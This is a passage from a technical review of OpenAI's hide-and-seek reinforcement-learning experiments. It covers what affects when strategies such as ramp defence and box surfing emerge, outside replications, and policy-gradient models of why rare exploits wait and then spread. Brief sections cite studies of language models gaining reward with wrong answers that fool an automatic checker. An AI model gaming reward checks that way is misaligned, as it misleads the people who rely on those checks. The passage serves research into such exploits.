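A batch in the default setup holds 64,000 chunks of play, each ten consecutive time steps long. That is 640,000 steps, about as many as one agent experiences in 2,700 full games. Baker and colleagues compared the default with batches of 32,000 and 128,000 chunks, and also tried 16,000 and 8,000.

Agents trained with batches of 32,000 chunks or more all needed roughly the same number of games to reach ramp defence, but larger batches got them there much sooner. Each update takes in more games, so the agents need fewer updates, and machines can play the extra games in parallel. With 16,000 or 8,000 chunks, training "never converged". The researchers don't say how many games they allowed or which stage these runs had reached, so the runs might have got to ramp defence eventually.

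Batch size seems to act more like a threshold than a gradual brake on progress. Halving the batch from the default 64,000 chunks to 32,000 made little difference, but agents trained with 16,000 did not reach the fourth stage, ramp defence. One likely reason is that a small batch contains too few successes with a rare manoeuvre to distinguish them from chance variation. If so, surfing might need larger batches than ramp defence, because it takes a longer chain of actions. The default was large enough for surfing to emerge, but the comparison ends at ramp defence, so it's unclear whether 128,000 chunks would shorten the 270-million-episode wait for surfing, or whether agents trained with 32,000 would ever surf.

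### Random layouts and walls

Baker and colleagues trained agents in seven versions of the game with the same batch size and counted the stages that appeared in each. Agents reached more stages when the layouts varied, even though they had more situations to master.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
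| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 2 (hiders carry boxes as shields) |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | none | 2 (hiders carry boxes as shields) |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | fixed | none | 2 |

Every version with walls produced all six stages, even when the game was one against one or the number and shape of the boxes were fixed. No version without walls got past the fourth stage, ramp defence. Versions without walls reached that stage when team size ranged from one to three, but those that always had a single hider never got past the second.

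Walls therefore seem to matter more for surfing than the other sources of variety, possibly because a hider can use a wall as one side of a fort. In the surfing game that Baker and colleagues describe in detail, the fort consisted of two boxes and an interior wall. In the open, hiders need boxes on every side, which leaves fewer for a seeker to ride. A lone hider also has to fetch all the boxes itself, so running away with a single box may be easier to learn.

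The researchers don't report how long they trained each version in the comparison, so some runs may have ended too early to reach later stages. They also didn't test walls in fixed positions while randomizing everything else, so the results can't separate the benefit of having walls from the benefit of rearranging them between games.

The simpler environment, where progress stopped at ramp defence, does have fixed interior walls, but it has only two boxes and one ramp, and the hiders can keep all three for themselves. Both boxes start inside a room in the corner, and the hiders push them into the doorways and lock them. Agents can't lock ramps in this environment, so the hiders pull the ramp into the room before closing it. Seekers outside then have no ramp to climb or box to ride. Longer training would probably not have led to surfing there, except perhaps in games where the hiders failed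 to secure the boxes and ramp.

Surf defence also appeared in the one-against-one games, although Baker and colleagues suspected that small teams of hiders often run out of time to lock every box. With seven boxes and two ramps, a lone hider has fewer than 11 steps per object during preparation, even if it builds nothing. Lone hiders could evidently learn the defence, but the stage count doesn't show how often they completed it.

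Baker and colleagues write that two other details of the game can "drastically increase" the amount of experience required, but they give no figures and don't name the stage they measured. One is the minimum number of elongated boxes, which is three in the default game. The other is who can undo a lock. The researchers tested this by giving each agent its own locks instead of letting teammates share them. With separate locks, a hider is presumably stuck with a box that a teammate locked in the wrong place.

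### What the networks see and share

Baker and colleagues also trained agents with a critic limited to the agent's own view instead of the entire arena. Ramp use then appeared after 89.2 million episodes rather than 76.6 million, about 16% later, and ramp defence never appeared within the same computing budget.

The restricted critic may have done more harm at the fourth stage because a hider inside a closed fort can't see whether a seeker is dragging a ramp towards it. A critic with the same view can't distinguish a fort that is about to be breached from a safe one, so it gives a poor estimate of what the hider gained by moving the ramps away earlier. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it. They also don't state the size of the budget, so the restricted critic may have made ramp defence much slower to learn rather than impossible.

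The comparisons of network designs make it less certain that ramp use spread quickly. In those comparisons, the default setup reached ramp use after 76.6 million episodes (19.7 hours) and ramp defence after 132.3 million episodes (34 hours). If both figures describe the same runs, the hiders took about 56 million episodes, or 14 hours, to respond, instead of the 10 million episodes in the chronology of the main runs.

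The researchers also simplified how the networks combine information about boxes, ramps and players. The default network uses self-attention to relate objects to one another before averaging over them. A network that only averages needed more games to reach ramp defence (145.4 million instead of 132.3 million) but less time (30.8 hours instead of 34), because each step took less computation.

Agents that each had their own network weights also went through all six stages, but they needed more play. Each network had to learn from its own agent's experience, whereas shared weights let every agent benefit immediately from what is learned in any agent's games. Baker and colleagues don't say how much more play was needed.

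Only the tests of separate weights and of the seven arena versions give direct evidence about surfing. The comparisons of batch sizes and of ways to combine information stop at ramp defence, and the timing for the restricted critic stops at ramp use. A change that speeds up the early stages may not make surfing appear much sooner. If agents started training with ramp defence already learned, they would need 110 million fewer episodes, but surfing would still take another 270 million unless the change also shortened the plateau.

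### Games with food

Changes to the rules had some of the largest effects on timing. In one variant, Baker and colleagues put five food pellets near the centre of the arena. Hiders earned extra points for being close to the food while their whole team was out of sight, so they learned to build their forts around it. The agents went through the first four stages, and the researchers report no surfing. However, the plots for this variant end at about 400 million episodes, only 20 million after surfing appeared in the main game, so the food may have delayed surfing slightly rather than prevented it.

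In a second variant, a single pellet disappeared when a hider came close and another appeared somewhere else in a central square. To keep eating safely, the hiders had to enclose the entire square. When the square's sides were a sixth as long as the arena's, they learned to do this after 15 billion samples of play. With sides a fifth as long, they needed about 45 billion. With sides a quarter as long, they never learned it and instead built a small fort without food.

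The middle square is only 44% larger in area than the smallest, but agents needed three times as much training to build a fort in it. In the largest square, which is 56% larger than the middle one, the strategy did not appear. A designer who tried only the largest square could easily conclude that agents couldn't build such a fort.

The third variant, the food-protection game, dropped hiding from the score. It used an otherwise empty, walled arena with three hiders, two seekers, seven elongated boxes and 50 food pellets scattered over a central square. Whenever a seeker collected a pellet, every seeker gained 3 points and the hiders lost 3. Seekers couldn't move during the first 100 of the game's 200 steps, and hiders couldn't move during the last 60. Once the seekers were free, hiders also lost a point for being too close to the outer wall, a rule meant to keep them near the food.

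The researchers hoped that the hiders would build one large fort around as much of the food as possible, but they never did. After about 70 billion samples, the hiders found a strategy that surprised the researchers. During the preparation phase, they searched for the frozen seekers, pushed them into a corner and walled them in with elongated boxes. Two hiders did the pushing while the third followed at a distance. When they had finished, the third quickly fetched a box and closed off the corner without trapping the other two. The hiders also learned to use two boxes so that the seekers couldn't break free.

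Baker and colleagues then varied the penalty for being near the wall. Without it, the hiders discovered the trap after 35 billion samples, and one of them stayed in the corner with the seekers. When the penalty applied from the start of the game, they needed 140 billion samples. In that version, the hiders learned to stay near the centre and push the seekers away with an elongated box.

The differences in behaviour suggest why the exploit emerged later in some versions. Without a penalty, a hider can push a seeker into the corner and stay there. If the penalty starts after preparation, the hider has to leave before preparation ends. If the penalty applies throughout, the hider loses points whenever it goes near the corner, so it first has to learn to push the seeker with a box. Each version requires a longer or more exact sequence of actions than the one before, and took about twice as much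 training.

Baker and colleagues don't say how many runs these rounded figures are based on, so some of the difference could be luck. A fourfold range that follows the difficulty of the task is less likely to be luck alone. If all three versions had been stopped at 50 billion samples, the trap would have appeared only in the version without a penalty.

The trap and surfing took similar amounts of play to appear. The trap appeared after 70 billion samples, or 350 million games if each sample is one time step. Surfing appeared after 380 million longer games, or about 91 billion steps. The trap was not a physics exploit, so exploits aren't the only surprising strategies that take this long to appear.

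### Reaching ramp defence on a different training system

Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) trained hide-and-seek agents to test SRL, a system that spreads reinforcement learning over many machines. They kept OpenAI's environment, network design and PPO settings. Their agents reached ramp defence up to three times as fast as OpenAI's when actions were computed on ordinary processors (CPUs), and up to five times as fast with graphics processors (GPUs). The researchers didn't know how much hardware OpenAI had used, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better software.

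The fastest runs also needed fewer games. Mei and colleagues attribute this partly to fresher data, because less time passed between playing a game and learning from it. This explanation is reasonable for an on-policy method. It also means that the engineering connecting the game to the learning algorithm, and not only the game and algorithm themselves, can change how many games are needed before a stage appears.

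The researchers doubled the size of the play area without making the games longer. On the same hardware, the agents took almost twice as long to reach ramp defence. Doubling both the hardware and the batch size halved the training time when CPUs chose the actions but barely helped when GPUs did. The largest run used more than 15,000 CPU cores, plus 32 GPUs to update the networks.

Mei and colleagues write that their system reproduced OpenAI's solution, but they report no surfing. Their appendix describes four stages, ending with the hiders locking the ramps. They also credit Baker and colleagues with discovering four stages, although the original work reported six. They probably knew about the other two, because Yi Wu is an author of both papers and helped create variants of the environment at OpenAI. They may have ended at ramp defence because OpenAI had published a training time for it,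 which made it a convenient benchmark.

Wu's connection to the original work also makes this reproduction less independent. It is still good evidence that the first four stages don't depend on OpenAI's private training software, since Mei and colleagues built their own.

The researchers may have needed only another day or so of training to test for surfing. A fifth of OpenAI's 34 hours is about seven hours, and at the same pace, 380 million episodes would take around 20 hours. It is unclear from the published results whether the researchers stopped before then or continued and saw nothing new.

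### Flying agents and a mismatch of units

*Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (Kamal, Niazi and Afzal, 2023) reports the first two strategies, chasing and fort building. Its agents fly like drones, so the researchers left out ramps. They replaced open layouts with rooms whose doors and windows hiders could block with movable objects. They also guided the hiders through four levels of increasing difficulty and rewarded them for closing an opening.

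Kamal and colleagues write that their hiders learned to build a shelter after 2.3 million steps, compared with 25 million in OpenAI's experiment. But OpenAI's figure was 25 million episodes of 240 steps each, or 6 billion steps. The batch sizes they compare are also in different units, since theirs is 3,072 steps and OpenAI's is 64,000 chunks of ten steps.

Correcting the first mistake makes their agents look even faster, because 2.3 million steps fill only about 750 full-length games. The gap mainly reflects how different the tasks were. A hider that earns points for blocking a doorway has much less to discover than one that earns points only for staying out of sight. The hiders were also still on the easiest level at 2.3 million steps and didn't reach the hardest until more than 15 million.

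In a more informative comparison, Kamal and colleagues trained hiders for 3.3 million steps with and without the four levels. Hiders without them learned only to run away, while those that started with easy rooms hid for longer and earned more reward. This suggests that a designed sequence of tasks can make fort building emerge earlier, at least over a short run. The researchers also count seekers flying up to and through a window as a form of ramp use, but this doesn't reproduce the third stage because there was no ramp. Their agents also couldn't have surfed from a ramp onto a box.

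Kamal and colleagues did see other odd behaviour in the physics. Seekers passed through walls when something hit them at high speed, and hiders wedged themselves into corners to avoid the collision penalty. The researchers call these behaviours "cheat-like", but they don't say when they began or whether passing through walls became a regular way to score. The plotted training covers roughly 20 million steps, or several thousand full-length games. If the seekers learned to pass through walls deliberately, they did so after far less play than surfing took. But passing through walls may have been an accident that they never learned to repeat.

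### Box surfing outside OpenAI

Madrona, a game engine for running many simulations at once, also has a version of hide-and-seek. Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) report in *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation* that this version runs at more than 1.9 million steps per second on a single GPU. This figure measures the simulator's speed, not the strategies agents learn in it.

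At that speed, simulating the 91 billion steps that preceded surfing would take about 13 hours. Learning would add to this, so the full training time is hard to predict. Madrona cut complete training runs for the cooperative cooking game Overcooked from over an hour to under a minute, but Overcooked is a much simpler environment.

Shacklett and colleagues rewrote the hide-and-seek environment for a new engine, Madrona. Training agents in this version would test whether surfing takes as long to emerge the second time. It could also help separate exploits of the game's rules from exploits of the way an engine handles collisions. Surfing should carry over only if the new version keeps the original rules for moving and grabbing, while ramp removal might disappear or work differently.

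No group outside OpenAI seems to have published a run in which agents that started from random weights learned to surf. Within OpenAI, surfing appeared in at least four setups: the main game, two one-against-one versions and the version with separate weights, so it is unlikely to have been a fluke of one run. Its timing is much less certain. OpenAI reported when surfing emerged only for the main game, at 380 million episodes, and no other team has shown whether its agents would need a similar number.

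## Why a rare success waits and then spreads under policy gradients

Policy-gradient training can produce a long plateau followed by a fast change in behaviour even when the game and the opponents stay the same. A model with only two strategies shows how this happens and gives a more precise version of the claim that a rare exploit soon dominates.

### A model with two strategies

Suppose a seeker outside a sealed fort makes a single choice. It uses the exploit with probability $p$ and otherwise plays normally, and the exploit earns $D$ more reward on average. The policy network gives each option a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. With two options, only the gap $z$ between the scores matters:

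$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The seeker uses the exploit in half of its games when the gap is zero, and in one game in a thousand when the gap is −6.9.

Plain policy gradient moves $z$ in proportion to the effect that a small change in $z$ would have on average reward. The average is $pD$ higher than the reward for normal play, and $p$ rises with $z$ at a rate of $p(1-p)$. If $k$ is the learning speed and $t$ is training time, then

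$$\frac{dz}{dt}=kD\,p(1-p),\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=p(1-p)\frac{dz}{dt}=kD\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) gives the equation for any number of actions. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the two-outcome version for language model training.

A larger $D$ speeds up growth because the exploit beats the average by more. The probability $p$ enters twice. A seeker has to use the exploit to learn from it, so useful examples arrive at a rate proportional to $p$. Each example then multiplies a small probability by some factor instead of adding a fixed amount, so the same update raises a probability of 0.1% by far fewer percentage points than one of 10%. The factor $1-p$ also enters twice. The exploit raises the average as it becomes common, which shrinks its advantage over that average, and the softmax curve flattens as $p$ approaches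 1.

In units of $1/(kD)$, $p$ takes about 905 to rise from 0.001 to 0.01, 95 more to reach 0.1 and 13 more to reach 0.5, so the exploit spends 89% of that time below a share of 1%. Going from 10% to 90% takes only 27. Someone who first notices the exploit at 10% will see it take over quickly, but its rise from 0.1% to 10% will have taken nearly 40 times as long as the rise from 10% to 90%.

Suppose one success raises the odds of using the exploit by about 1%. One unit is then 100 games, and the three steps take about 90,500, 9,500 and 1,300 games. The number of successes per step varies much less, at roughly 230, 250 and 310, so the early growth is slow mainly because successes are rare.

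### Natural gradient and normalized rewards

Natural gradient measures the size of an update by how much it changes the action probabilities, rather than the scores behind them. In the two-strategy model this removes one factor of $p(1-p)$:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=kD\,p(1-p).$$

Hennes and colleagues relate this to replicator dynamics, an equation from evolutionary theory in which a strategy grows in proportion to its share and to how far it beats the average. Under replicator dynamics, the same three steps take about 2.3, 2.4 and 2.2 units, so there is no long plateau followed by a sudden rise. Starting at 0.0001 instead of 0.001 adds only 2.3 units, compared with about 9,000 under plain policy gradient.

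Rad and colleagues analyse GRPO, a method that samples several answers to the same question and divides each answer's advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. When successes are rare, the spread is small, so dividing by it enlarges the advantage of each success. With this division, the exponent in the growth equation drops from 2 to 3/2, and $D$ cancels out.

| Rise in $p$ | Plain policy gradient | Advantages normalized per question | Natural gradient |
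|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 905 | 43 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 95 | 14 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 13 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 13 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 95 | 14 | 2.4 |

The learning speed $k$ means something different for each method, so the table can be used to compare steps within a column but not to rank the methods by speed. The update rule evidently has a large effect on how suddenly an exploit spreads.

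Rad and colleagues also tested part of their theory by training a language model to write Python code while deliberately corrupting the rewards. The theory predicts that the model will get worse once wrong programs earn reward more often than correct ones, and accuracy did start falling at that point. This result supports the equation's prediction about the direction of learning, but it is weaker evidence for the exact shape of the growth curve.

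### What PPO changes

*Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) describes natural gradient as the method underlying PPO. PPO only approximates natural gradient, however, and several of its details matter for rare successes. With exact natural gradient, an exploit in hide-and-seek should have spread without a long, slow start.

The hide-and-seek system normalized advantages, but over an entire buffer of recent play. According to *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, a buffer held 320,000 chunks of ten steps from many different situations. A few box rides would hardly change the spread of advantages in so much data, so the normalization mostly rescales $k$ and wouldn't give them the boost that rare successes get in GRPO.

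PPO also trains on each chunk more than once. One optimization step consisted of 60 smaller updates on 64,000 chunks each, or about 12 uses per chunk, and the system kept a chunk for at most four steps. A lucky ride could therefore contribute to about 48 small updates at most.

Clipping limits how much those repeated updates can change the policy, but it applies to each action separately, not to a whole strategy. An action that gained the full 20% at every policy update would go from a probability of 0.001 to 0.5 in 35 updates, so clipping alone can't explain a plateau of hundreds of millions of games. A strategy that needs ten unlikely actions in a row can grow even faster, because the sequence becomes about six times as likely if each action becomes 20% more likely ($1.2^{10}\approx 6.2$). If each becomes 20% less likely, the sequence falls to about a tenth of its earlier probability.

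The entropy bonus helps a little. In the two-strategy model, a bonus with weight $w$ has the same effect as replacing $D$ with

$$D+w\ln\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

With the hide-and-seek weight of 0.01 and $p=0.001$, the added term is about 0.07. If the exploit's normalized advantage is one standard deviation, this term speeds up the exploit's growth by about 7%. With plain policy gradient, growth still depends on $p^2$, so it still starts slowly.

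### Waiting for the first success

The growth equation describes an average over infinitely many games. A real batch may contain no successes at all. If each episode has a chance $q$ of success, $n$ independent episodes contain none with probability

$$(1-q)^n.$$

A full hide-and-seek buffer holds about as many steps as one agent takes in 13,300 games, so 10,000 is a realistic value for $n$. At that size, 99% of batches contain no success if $q$ is one in a million, but only about one batch in 22,000 contains none if $q$ is one in a thousand.

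The first success takes $1/q$ games on average. If $q$ were one in a million, that would be a million games, or about 15 minutes at the pace of OpenAI's runs. For there to be an even chance of no rides in the 270 million games between ramp defence and surfing, $q$ would have to be about one in 390 million. Unless complete rides were that unlikely for most of the plateau, some seekers probably surfed long before the researchers noticed.

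Slow growth after the first success can easily last longer than the wait for that success. If each success raises the odds of using the exploit by 1%, an exploit that starts at one in a million needs about 100 million games to become common under plain policy gradient. The wait for the first success takes about one million of those games.

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same formula for language models that make several attempts at a problem. If every attempt fails, the rewards are all equal, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. In hide-and-seek, seekers also gain and lose points for many reasons other than rides, so their policy keeps changing even in batches without a ride. Some of those changes can make the next ride less likely.

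### How training can lose a success

When a network uses the same weights in every situation, learning about one thing disturbs others. Suppose each of 10,000 games randomly raises or lowers the exploit's score by as much as one success raises it. These changes mostly cancel, but they typically leave a net change as large as the effect of 100 successes. If the batch has only ten successes, this noise is ten times as strong as the signal. Over 100 such batches, the noise grows tenfold and the signal a hundredfold, so the two become equal, provided the exploit hasn't become rarer in the meantime.

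*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) likewise finds that when successes are rare, the learner needs large batches to estimate the right direction reliably, which fits the failure of small batches in hide-and-seek. The paper also proves that learning can plateau even with exact gradients if the successful examples carry little information about the features the network needs to learn.

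A learner can also stop trying a good action because it keeps reinforcing a worse one. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) studies a natural-gradient learner with two actions and a fixed baseline, the reward level against which it compares each result. If the baseline is too low, even the worse action earns more than the baseline, so each use makes that action more likely. The chance of never trying the better action again is the product of $1-p_t$ over all future games, where $p_t$ is the chance of trying it in game $t$ if it hasn't been tried in the meantime. If $p_t$ starts at 1% and halves after every game, the chance of never trying it again is about 98%.

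Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) prove in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* that this can happen with any number of actions. With exact gradients, natural gradient converges much faster than plain policy gradient. With sampled actions, it can settle permanently on a worse action, because each time the learner chooses an action, it becomes more likely to choose it again. Plain policy gradient still approaches the best action in their setting, though slowly. Their proofs cover a single repeated decision with positive rewards and no critic. PPO's critic and clipping may make settling on a worse action less likely, but the faster growth in the natural-gradient column may still come with this risk.

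Raising the learning rate isn't a safe remedy either. Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, find that performance collapses above a threshold learning rate, which depends on the success rate and response length. They also show that the success rate can stall below 100% when the learning rate is fixed, so even an exploit that spreads well may never take over completely.

A policy-gradient learner can also be slow to adapt when its opponent changes. Hennes and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, where one player wins by matching the other's choice of heads or tails. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the switch, the learner has made tails so unlikely that it recovers slowly. Adding a third option that always loses slows it further. Hedge, an older learning algorithm closely related to replicator dynamics,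 adapts quickly.

Something similar could have happened to surfing. While seekers could still carry ramps to forts, climbing onto a box usually wasted time, so training would tend to make it less likely. Once hiders locked the ramps away, climbing onto a box became valuable, but its probability may already have been very low.

Hennes and colleagues propose a small change to policy gradient that speeds up recovery by bypassing the softmax step when computing the update. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, found that this change makes the updates noisier when actions are sampled, so a method that responds strongly to a rare success will also do so when the success was luck.

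### Skills that interfere with one another

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, explain how learning one skill can create a plateau for another. Their smallest example has two situations, each with a different correct action, and a network that shares one weight between them. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the probabilities of the correct action in each situation, and let $g_1=J_1(1-J_1)$ and $g_2=J_2(1-J_2)$. Then

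$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt}=2g_1^2-g_1g_2,$$

and the equation for $J_2$ is the same with the two swapped. The squared term is the growth rule of the two-strategy model. The other term is the damage done by learning in the other situation.

With $J_1=0.1$ and $J_2=0.5$, $J_2$ rises at a rate of about 0.10, while $J_1$ falls at about 0.006, because improving the better skill makes the weaker one worse. This interference disappears once $J_2$ is close to 1, but $J_1$ then has to grow from an even lower level.

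The plateau requires both interference and an on-policy learner, which gets few useful examples of a skill it rarely performs. In supervised learning, where a teacher supplies the right answer however badly the network performs, the same shared weight causes no plateau. Schaul and colleagues confirmed this in simulations by removing one condition at a time. The very flat plateaus disappeared when they used either separate networks or training on randomly chosen actions. With both conditions present, 20% of runs went through a plateau where average progress slowed to one part in 100,000 or less.

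With eight situations, most of the learning curves rose in steps, and each plateau was much longer than the one before. Hide-and-seek fits this pattern only loosely. The wait for surfing was the longest, but ramp defence followed ramp use unusually quickly.

OpenAI's runs with separate network weights for each agent partly test whether interference between hiders and seekers caused the plateau. If it had, separating the weights should have helped, but those agents needed more play than agents with shared weights. Each network also had less experience to learn from, which could have hidden a benefit. The result makes interference between agents less likely as the main cause, but it doesn't rule out interference between a single seeker's skills, which still shared one network.

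Schaul and colleagues suggest more direct tests, such as training on a fixed set of games or changing the size of the network. If a plateau shrinks in both cases, interference is a likely cause. They also point out that many reinforcement-learning systems show no visible plateaus, even on complex tasks.

### When the best strategy first becomes rarer

The two-strategy model is also simplified in a way that may make the exploit look too strong. With exact gradients, the exploit's probability can only rise in this model, but with a third option it can fall first. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three actions that earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. In one run, the learner starts with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, and after 100 updates it is close to the best policy. In another, the first two probabilities are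 swapped, so the best action starts at 1%. The learner first moves towards the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 updates to get away from it.

The second-best action starts out more common, so its probability grows faster. Once it dominates, the average reward is near 0.9 and the best action has an advantage of only about 0.1. Both runs use exact gradients, so sampling noise has no effect.

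In hide-and-seek, surfing competed with seekers' other tactics against forts, such as searching for gaps or catching hiders before they finished building. If those tactics were improving during the plateau, they could have slowed the spread of surfing even though surfing worked better against a finished fort. This is speculation, because OpenAI didn't publish how often seekers used each tactic.

Mei and colleagues prove that the learner eventually finds the best action. After $t$ updates, its average reward falls short of the maximum by no more than $1/(c^2t)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability the learner gives the best action during training. If that probability drops to one in a thousand, $c^2$ is one in a million, and the guarantee is useless for a very long time. They also show that an entropy bonus speeds up convergence, but note that it encourages exploration without regard to what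 the learner is uncertain about.

Li and colleagues built a much worse case, a chain of situations with at most three actions in each. The learner starts with equal probabilities for the actions and has exact gradients. In each situation, the best action becomes less likely until the learner has nearly mastered the situation two places earlier in the chain. Ignoring constants, mastering a situation takes at least as long as that earlier one took, raised to the power 1.5. If the first takes 100 updates, every second situation after it takes at least 1,000, then about 32,000, then about 5.6 million.

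This chain was designed to be as difficult as possible, so the numbers don't predict how long training takes in an ordinary game. But surfing plausibly has the same dependence between steps. Climbing onto a box is worth little to a seeker that can't yet ride it, so training may discourage the climb until the seeker gets better at riding. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes one remedy, a penalty that grows steeply as any action's probability approaches zero. The penalty gives a much better guarantee on training time, but it also stops useless actions from becoming very rare.

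### Exploits that take several steps

Surfing takes several choices, and a model that includes them still starts slowly. Suppose the exploit needs five correct choices in a row, each with a probability of about 25%, and is rewarded only if all five are right. The probability of the whole sequence then starts at about 0.001. If each choice has its own score, plain policy gradient takes about 364 units to raise that probability to 0.01, 66 more to reach 0.1 and 24 more to reach 0.5. This is faster than with a single choice, because one success makes all five correct choices more likely, but the first tenfold increase still takes most of the time.

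Delayed rewards make it harder to credit the early steps of an exploit. Baker and colleagues' training procedure reduces the direct credit an action gets for a later surprise by about 5% for each step in between. If a seeker climbs onto a box 50 steps before it first sees a hider, the climb gets about 7% of the direct credit. The critic can make up for this by learning that a seeker on top of a loose box is in a promising position, but it needs examples of successful rides to learn that. Seekers probably learned more from the first few rides about the final jump than about how to get onto the box.

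A recent result suggests that the length of a sequence may matter less than how precise it has to be. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, solve a model in which an agent makes a series of moves and earns most of its reward for ending near a target. If it starts $d$ target widths away, where the width includes the agent's own random variation, the learning time for large $d$ grows roughly as

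$$\frac{e^{d^2/2}}{d^2}.$$

According to the exact formula, learning takes about 46 times as long when the agent starts four widths from the target instead of two, if it has to end up within a tenth of a width. Splitting the journey into more moves barely changes how long the agent takes to learn to reach the target. It mainly adds a later period of learning in which the agent straightens its path.

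In this model, however, the agent chooses all its moves in advance, and any moves that add up to the right displacement work. A seeker has to carry out its steps in order and react to where the box is, so long sequences are probably harder for seekers than for Vastola and Rajan's agent.

Their model may also explain why random layouts helped in hide-and-seek. When the target's position varies widely with something the agent can observe, learning slows much less as rewards become rarer. The easier cases teach the agent to respond to what it observes, and its responses temporarily become more varied, which adds exploration. A random layout could likewise put a box beside a ramp in some games, making part of the ride unnecessary.

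### Fitting the model to surfing

The two-strategy model is easy to fit to the date when surfing appeared. Suppose the researchers noticed surfing when it reached 10% of the relevant games, 270 million episodes after ramp defence. For almost any starting share, some value of $kD$ gives that wait.

| Growth rule | Share at ramp defence | Episodes from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 0.1% | 3.6 million |
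| Plain policy gradient | 1% | 38 million |
| Natural gradient | 0.1% | 126 million |

All three versions fit the date, but their predictions for what happened next differ by a factor of 35. Only a record of how often seekers surfed could distinguish between them. Even a close fit to that record wouldn't prove that the growth rule caused the plateau, because interference between skills or a slow change in how hiders built their forts could produce a similar curve.

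The model also treats $D$ as constant, although $D$ depends on what the hiders do. Surfing gains the seekers little if the fort has a gap or a ramp is still free, and nothing if every box is locked. As surfing spreads, hiders have more reason to lock boxes, so $D$ can shrink before the exploit becomes dominant. A fast rise from 1% to 10% may therefore stop short of 90%.

Higher reward wouldn't show that surfing had spread, either. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies language models that can earn reward with wrong answers that fool an automatic checker. In its idealized model, the total share of accepted answers never falls during training, but the part that comes from wrong answers can rise, fall or stay the same. Seekers could likewise have earned more reward by searching better while surfing remained rare.

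Researchers could test the growth rule directly by making two copies of a saved policy from the plateau and adjusting them so that one surfs in 0.1% of games and the other in 0.2%. They would then train both further against hiders that no longer learn. Surfing should initially grow about four times as fast in the 0.2% copy as in the 0.1% copy under plain policy gradient, and about twice as fast under natural gradient.

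## What competition adds to exploration

Designing new tasks for learning agents takes a lot of work, a difficulty Leibo and colleagues call "the problem problem". They suggest that an autocurriculum can do some of that work. They see the same pattern in evolution, where early photosynthesizing organisms added oxygen to the atmosphere and changed the conditions for everything that evolved later.

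Leibo and colleagues define a challenge as a change in how well one policy does compared with others. When hiders start building forts, chasing becomes much less useful, even though the seekers are as good at it as before. Baker and colleagues explain hide-and-seek this way and call the strategies "solely a result of the autocurriculum induced by multi-agent competition".

The claim that these discoveries came solely from competition is too strong, since agents that competed in arenas without walls never got past ramp defence. It is also unclear whether the same agents in the same arena would have made the discoveries without competition.

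### Physical self-play before hide-and-seek

Two years earlier, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues had trained simulated bodies to compete in four physical games, also with MuJoCo and PPO (*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, 2017). In the sumo game, two humanoids or two four-legged "ants" try to knock each other over or push each other out of a ring. In one run, an agent learned to charge and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge, though nobody had rewarded either move. Bansal and colleagues argue that self-play provides "a perfect curriculum" because the opponents are always about equally skilled.

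But competition couldn't get these agents started. They scored only at the end of a game, and a humanoid that can't yet stand almost never wins by moving at random. The researchers therefore began by rewarding basic movement at every step and reduced this reward to zero over about the first 10–15% of training. When they kept the reward throughout training, the sumo agents just stood up and moved towards the centre of the ring, and they usually lost to agents that had trained mainly on winning.

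Hide-and-seek agents didn't need this help, probably because their spherical bodies can't fall over and the game gives points at every step after the preparation phase. Surfing is more like the humanoid's first win, because a seeker is very unlikely to do it by chance and competition can reward it only after it has happened.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, still attributes the speed of self-play to its curriculum, the many small steps from easy opponents to hard ones. It uses this to explain why AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only from self-play, trained in days, while AlphaGo, which learned partly from human games, took weeks or months. The two programs differed in other ways too, so their training times don't show how much the curriculum contributed.

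### How competition could have led to surfing

Competition can increase the reward for a rare trick by making the usual strategy less effective. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes training two hiders and one seeker in an arena with a room in one corner. The hiders averaged about −20 points per game when they could only run away, and about 30 once they had learned to block the door. The seeker's score is the opposite of the hiders', so its average fell from about 20 to about −30. It then had about 50 more points to gain from finding another way in.

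In the two-strategy model of policy-gradient learning, a bigger gain in reward from an exploit makes it spread faster after its first successes, but doesn't produce the first success. The hiders don't have to keep learning for that gain to be large, because a fixed hider that always blocked the door would make ordinary searching just as unrewarding.

Earlier stages can also leave skills that later tricks reuse. As an example with invented probabilities, take a trick that requires four moves in a row, each with a probability of 0.01. If the moves are independent, the chance of the whole trick is

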